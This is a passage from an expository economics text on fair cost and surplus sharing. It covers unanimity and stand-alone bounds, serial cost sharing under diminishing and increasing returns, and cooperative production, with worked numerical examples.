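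g_H may be more attractive for pollution. Suppose three factories can each emit up to 20 tonnes. A total of 30 tonnes is harmless, and each tonne beyond that costs €1,000 to clean up. The factories emit 5, 12 and 19 tonnes, so the clean-up costs €6,000. The unanimity ceiling charges a factory at most €1,000 for each of its own tonnes above 10, so the ceilings are €0, €2,000 and €9,000. Splitting the cost in proportion to emissions violates the first ceiling, because the factory that emits 5 tonnes would pay €833 instead of nothing.

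One family of tight floors here works like a tax. Each factory pays at least a fixed rate for every tonne above 10, and receives at most the same rate for every tonne below 10. The floor g_L has a rate of zero, so clean factories never receive anything. The floor g_H has a rate of €1,000 and gives shares of −€5,000, €2,000 and €9,000, so the cleanest factory in effect sells its unused allowance to the others.

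### Serial cost sharing

A floor and a ceiling don't determine the exact shares. One simple way to choose them is to take a weighted average of each agent's floor and ceiling, using the same weights for everyone and setting them so that the shares add up to W. In the second workshop, with g_L as the floor, Ann would get 1.6 and Bob 14.4.

A better-known rule is *serial cost sharing*, which Moulin and Shenker (1992), in *Serial Cost Sharing*, proposed for a technology with diminishing returns:

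1. The agent with the smallest demand q₁ pays 1/n of what it would cost to serve n agents with that demand.
2. The agent with the next smallest demand q₂ pays the same amount, plus 1/(n − 1) of the extra cost of raising everyone except the first agent to q₂.
3. The next agent pays as much as the second, plus 1/(n − 2) of the extra cost of raising everyone except the first two to q₃, and so on.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cem demand 1, 2 and 3 units of water, and supplying q units costs q². Ann pays a third of 3², which is 3. Bob pays 3 plus half of (5² − 3²), which is 11. Cem pays 11 plus (6² − 5²), which is 22.

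| | Ann | Bob | Cem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cost of being the only user (g_L) | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Serial share | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| Unanimity ceiling | 3 | 12 | 27 |
| Average-cost share | 6 | 12 | 18 |

Average-cost pricing charges everyone 6 per unit, so Ann pays twice her ceiling. Bob's and Cem's demands raise the average cost, and if Cem doubled his, she would pay 9. Her serial share would still be 3, because it depends only on her own demand and on smaller ones.

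This independence also explains why the serial rule implements the stand-alone floor and the unanimity ceiling. Bob's share stays the same if we reduce all larger demands to his own. When W is supermodular, his share also rises when any smaller demand rises. So his share is largest when all other demands are at least as large as his, and it then equals his unanimity share. It is smallest when everyone else has the lowest type, and it then equals g_L.

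Moulin and Shenker also prove that when agents choose their demands strategically and have convex, monotonic preferences, the rule has a unique equilibrium. Agents can find it by repeatedly ruling out demands that are worse than some alternative whatever the others do, and no group can profitably deviate from it together. Moulin and Shenker show that no other smooth cost-sharing rule has a unique Nash equilibrium for all such preferences.

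### Serial rules under increasing returns

When each extra unit costs less than the one before, the unanimity share becomes a floor on what each user should pay. Suppose three users demand 3, 9 and 18 units, and q units cost √q. Their unanimity shares are 1, 1.73 and 2.45, but average-cost pricing charges them 0.55, 1.64 and 3.29. *Decreasing Serial Cost Sharing under Economies of Scale* (de Frutos, 1998) uses this example to argue that average-cost pricing overcharges the largest user, who creates most of the savings. It proposes a *decreasing* serial rule, which starts with the largest demand. The largest user pays 2.45 whatever the others demand, and the users demanding 9 and 3 units pay 1.78 and 1.25.

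However, the decreasing rule may charge small users more than they would pay alone. If one user demands 50 units and another 3, the small user pays 2.28, although 3 units cost only 1.73. If a third user joins and demands 10 units, the small user's share falls to 1.71. De Frutos recommends the rule only if users can't supply themselves or if their demands are similar enough to avoid the problem.

Under the original serial rule with increasing returns, no user or group of users pays more than it would on its own. Truchon and Téjédo (2002) note this in *Monotonicity and Bounds for Cost Shares under the Path Serial Rule* and extend the result to users who each request several goods.

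Bogomolnaia and Moulin show that both rules implement tight guarantees. The original rule pairs the unanimity share with g_L, and the decreasing rule pairs it with g_H. Which rule is fairer depends on the reason for sharing. Under increasing returns, every tight ceiling except g_L may charge someone who demands nothing. Such a charge makes no sense for a group that pools orders to get a discount, but it can make sense for vaccination, where people who don't take part deprive the others of a benefit.

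Strategic behaviour is harder to handle under increasing returns. De Frutos proves that a smooth rule must be dictatorial if it has an equilibrium for all convex and monotonic preferences and always charges an agent more when she demands more. If agents' preferences are quasi-linear, both serial rules have an equilibrium, but average-cost pricing doesn't always have one.

### When people choose how much to work

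In Bogomolnaia and Moulin's model, types are given and agents are fully responsible for them, so someone who can't work fares much the same as someone who doesn't want to. The model also assumes that agents can transfer benefits one for one. An older literature on cooperative production drops these assumptions. Agents there have preferences over combinations of work and output, and a good rule must set how much everyone works as well as what they receive. The unanimity benchmark is then a level of welfare again, as it was for cakes and commodities.

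This literature, which includes Moulin's *Welfare bounds in the cooperative production problem* (1992), has another main benchmark besides the unanimity level. This is *free access*, the welfare an agent would have if she could use the technology alone, with an equal share of any common resources. According to Thomson, when returns never increase, the unanimity level is a feasible lower bound, and free access can serve as an upper bound because working together makes everyone's effort less productive. When returns never decrease, free access becomes a lower bound.

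Moulin's *Joint Ownership of a Convex Technology* (1990) compares three solutions for sharing a technology with diminishing returns. The first gives everyone the same benefit at the prices that support the efficient outcome. The second gives everyone the same output per unit of input. The third makes everyone as well off as if they could exchange input for output at a common fixed rate. Thomson notes that the third is efficient and respects the free-access ceiling.

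However, the ceiling can conflict with no-envy. Even with diminishing returns and convex preferences, sometimes no efficient and envy-free arrangement keeps everyone at or below the ceiling. Guarantees conflict with growth here too. Bogomolnaia and Moulin report that in cooperative production the unanimity guarantee is incompatible with requiring that a better technology never make anyone worse off.

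The choice of bound can also determine the rule. In *Cooperative production*, Fleurbaey and Maniquet (1996) derived egalitarian-equivalent rules from two weak lower bounds, whereas Moulin derived the competitive rule with equal budgets from a stronger one.

### When the direction changes

Some problems are neither submodular nor supermodular. Suppose three people own a café that earns 30 an hour but can only stay open while at least two of them are there. If they all arrive at opening time, earnings depend on the second-longest stay. Each owner's unanimity share is 10 for each hour they stay.

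- If the owners stay for 0, 6 and 6 hours, the café earns 180. The unanimity shares add up to only 120, so everyone can get at least their own.
- If they stay for 0, 0 and 6 hours, the café earns nothing. The unanimity shares add up to 60, so not everyone can get theirs.

The unanimity share is therefore neither a floor nor a ceiling. There is a family of tight floors and a family of tight ceilings, and each family depends on a benchmark stay. With a benchmark of 6 hours, for example, the floor is 60 for someone who stays 6 hours and −30 for someone who doesn't come. If only one owner comes, the other two must then pay that owner 30 each.

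*Uniform externalities* (Moulin 1990) offers a test that still applies. If the unanimity shares add up to less than the total, everyone should get at least their share, and if they add up to more, everyone should get at most their share. A division that passes this test always exists. But an agent who knows only her own type can't tell which case she is in, so the test alone doesn't give her a floor.

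### Three or more agents

For two agents, Bogomolnaia and Moulin describe all the tight guarantees on the other side of the unanimity share, assuming that W is smooth and strictly submodular or supermodular. Each guarantee pairs every type with a partner type, and the promises to the two types add up to exactly W for that pair. Partnership is symmetric, and larger types have smaller partners. The promise to type x rises with x at the same rate as W does when the other agent's type is held fixed at x's partner.

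In the first workshop, where types range from 0 to 2, one natural choice is to pair x with 2 − x. This gives a ceiling of 0.35(1 + x), which is 0.35 for Ann and 1.06 for Bob. This ceiling lies between the two stand-alone ceilings. Any other pairing with these properties also works, and there are infinitely many.

Nobody has found a comparable description for three or more agents, where each agent faces a group instead of a single partner. One difficulty is that some tight guarantees for larger groups never equal the unanimity share. With two agents, every tight guarantee equals it for some type, which gives the calculation a starting point. For larger groups, Bogomolnaia and Moulin have a complete list of tight guarantees only for problems like the queue, where W adds up separate terms for the highest type, the second highest and so on.

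Even the case of several indivisible goods with cash and additive values is only partly solved. Adding up tight ceilings for the separate goods gives a tight ceiling for all of them together, but it is unknown whether every tight ceiling has this form. Bogomolnaia and Moulin have proved this only for two agents and two goods.
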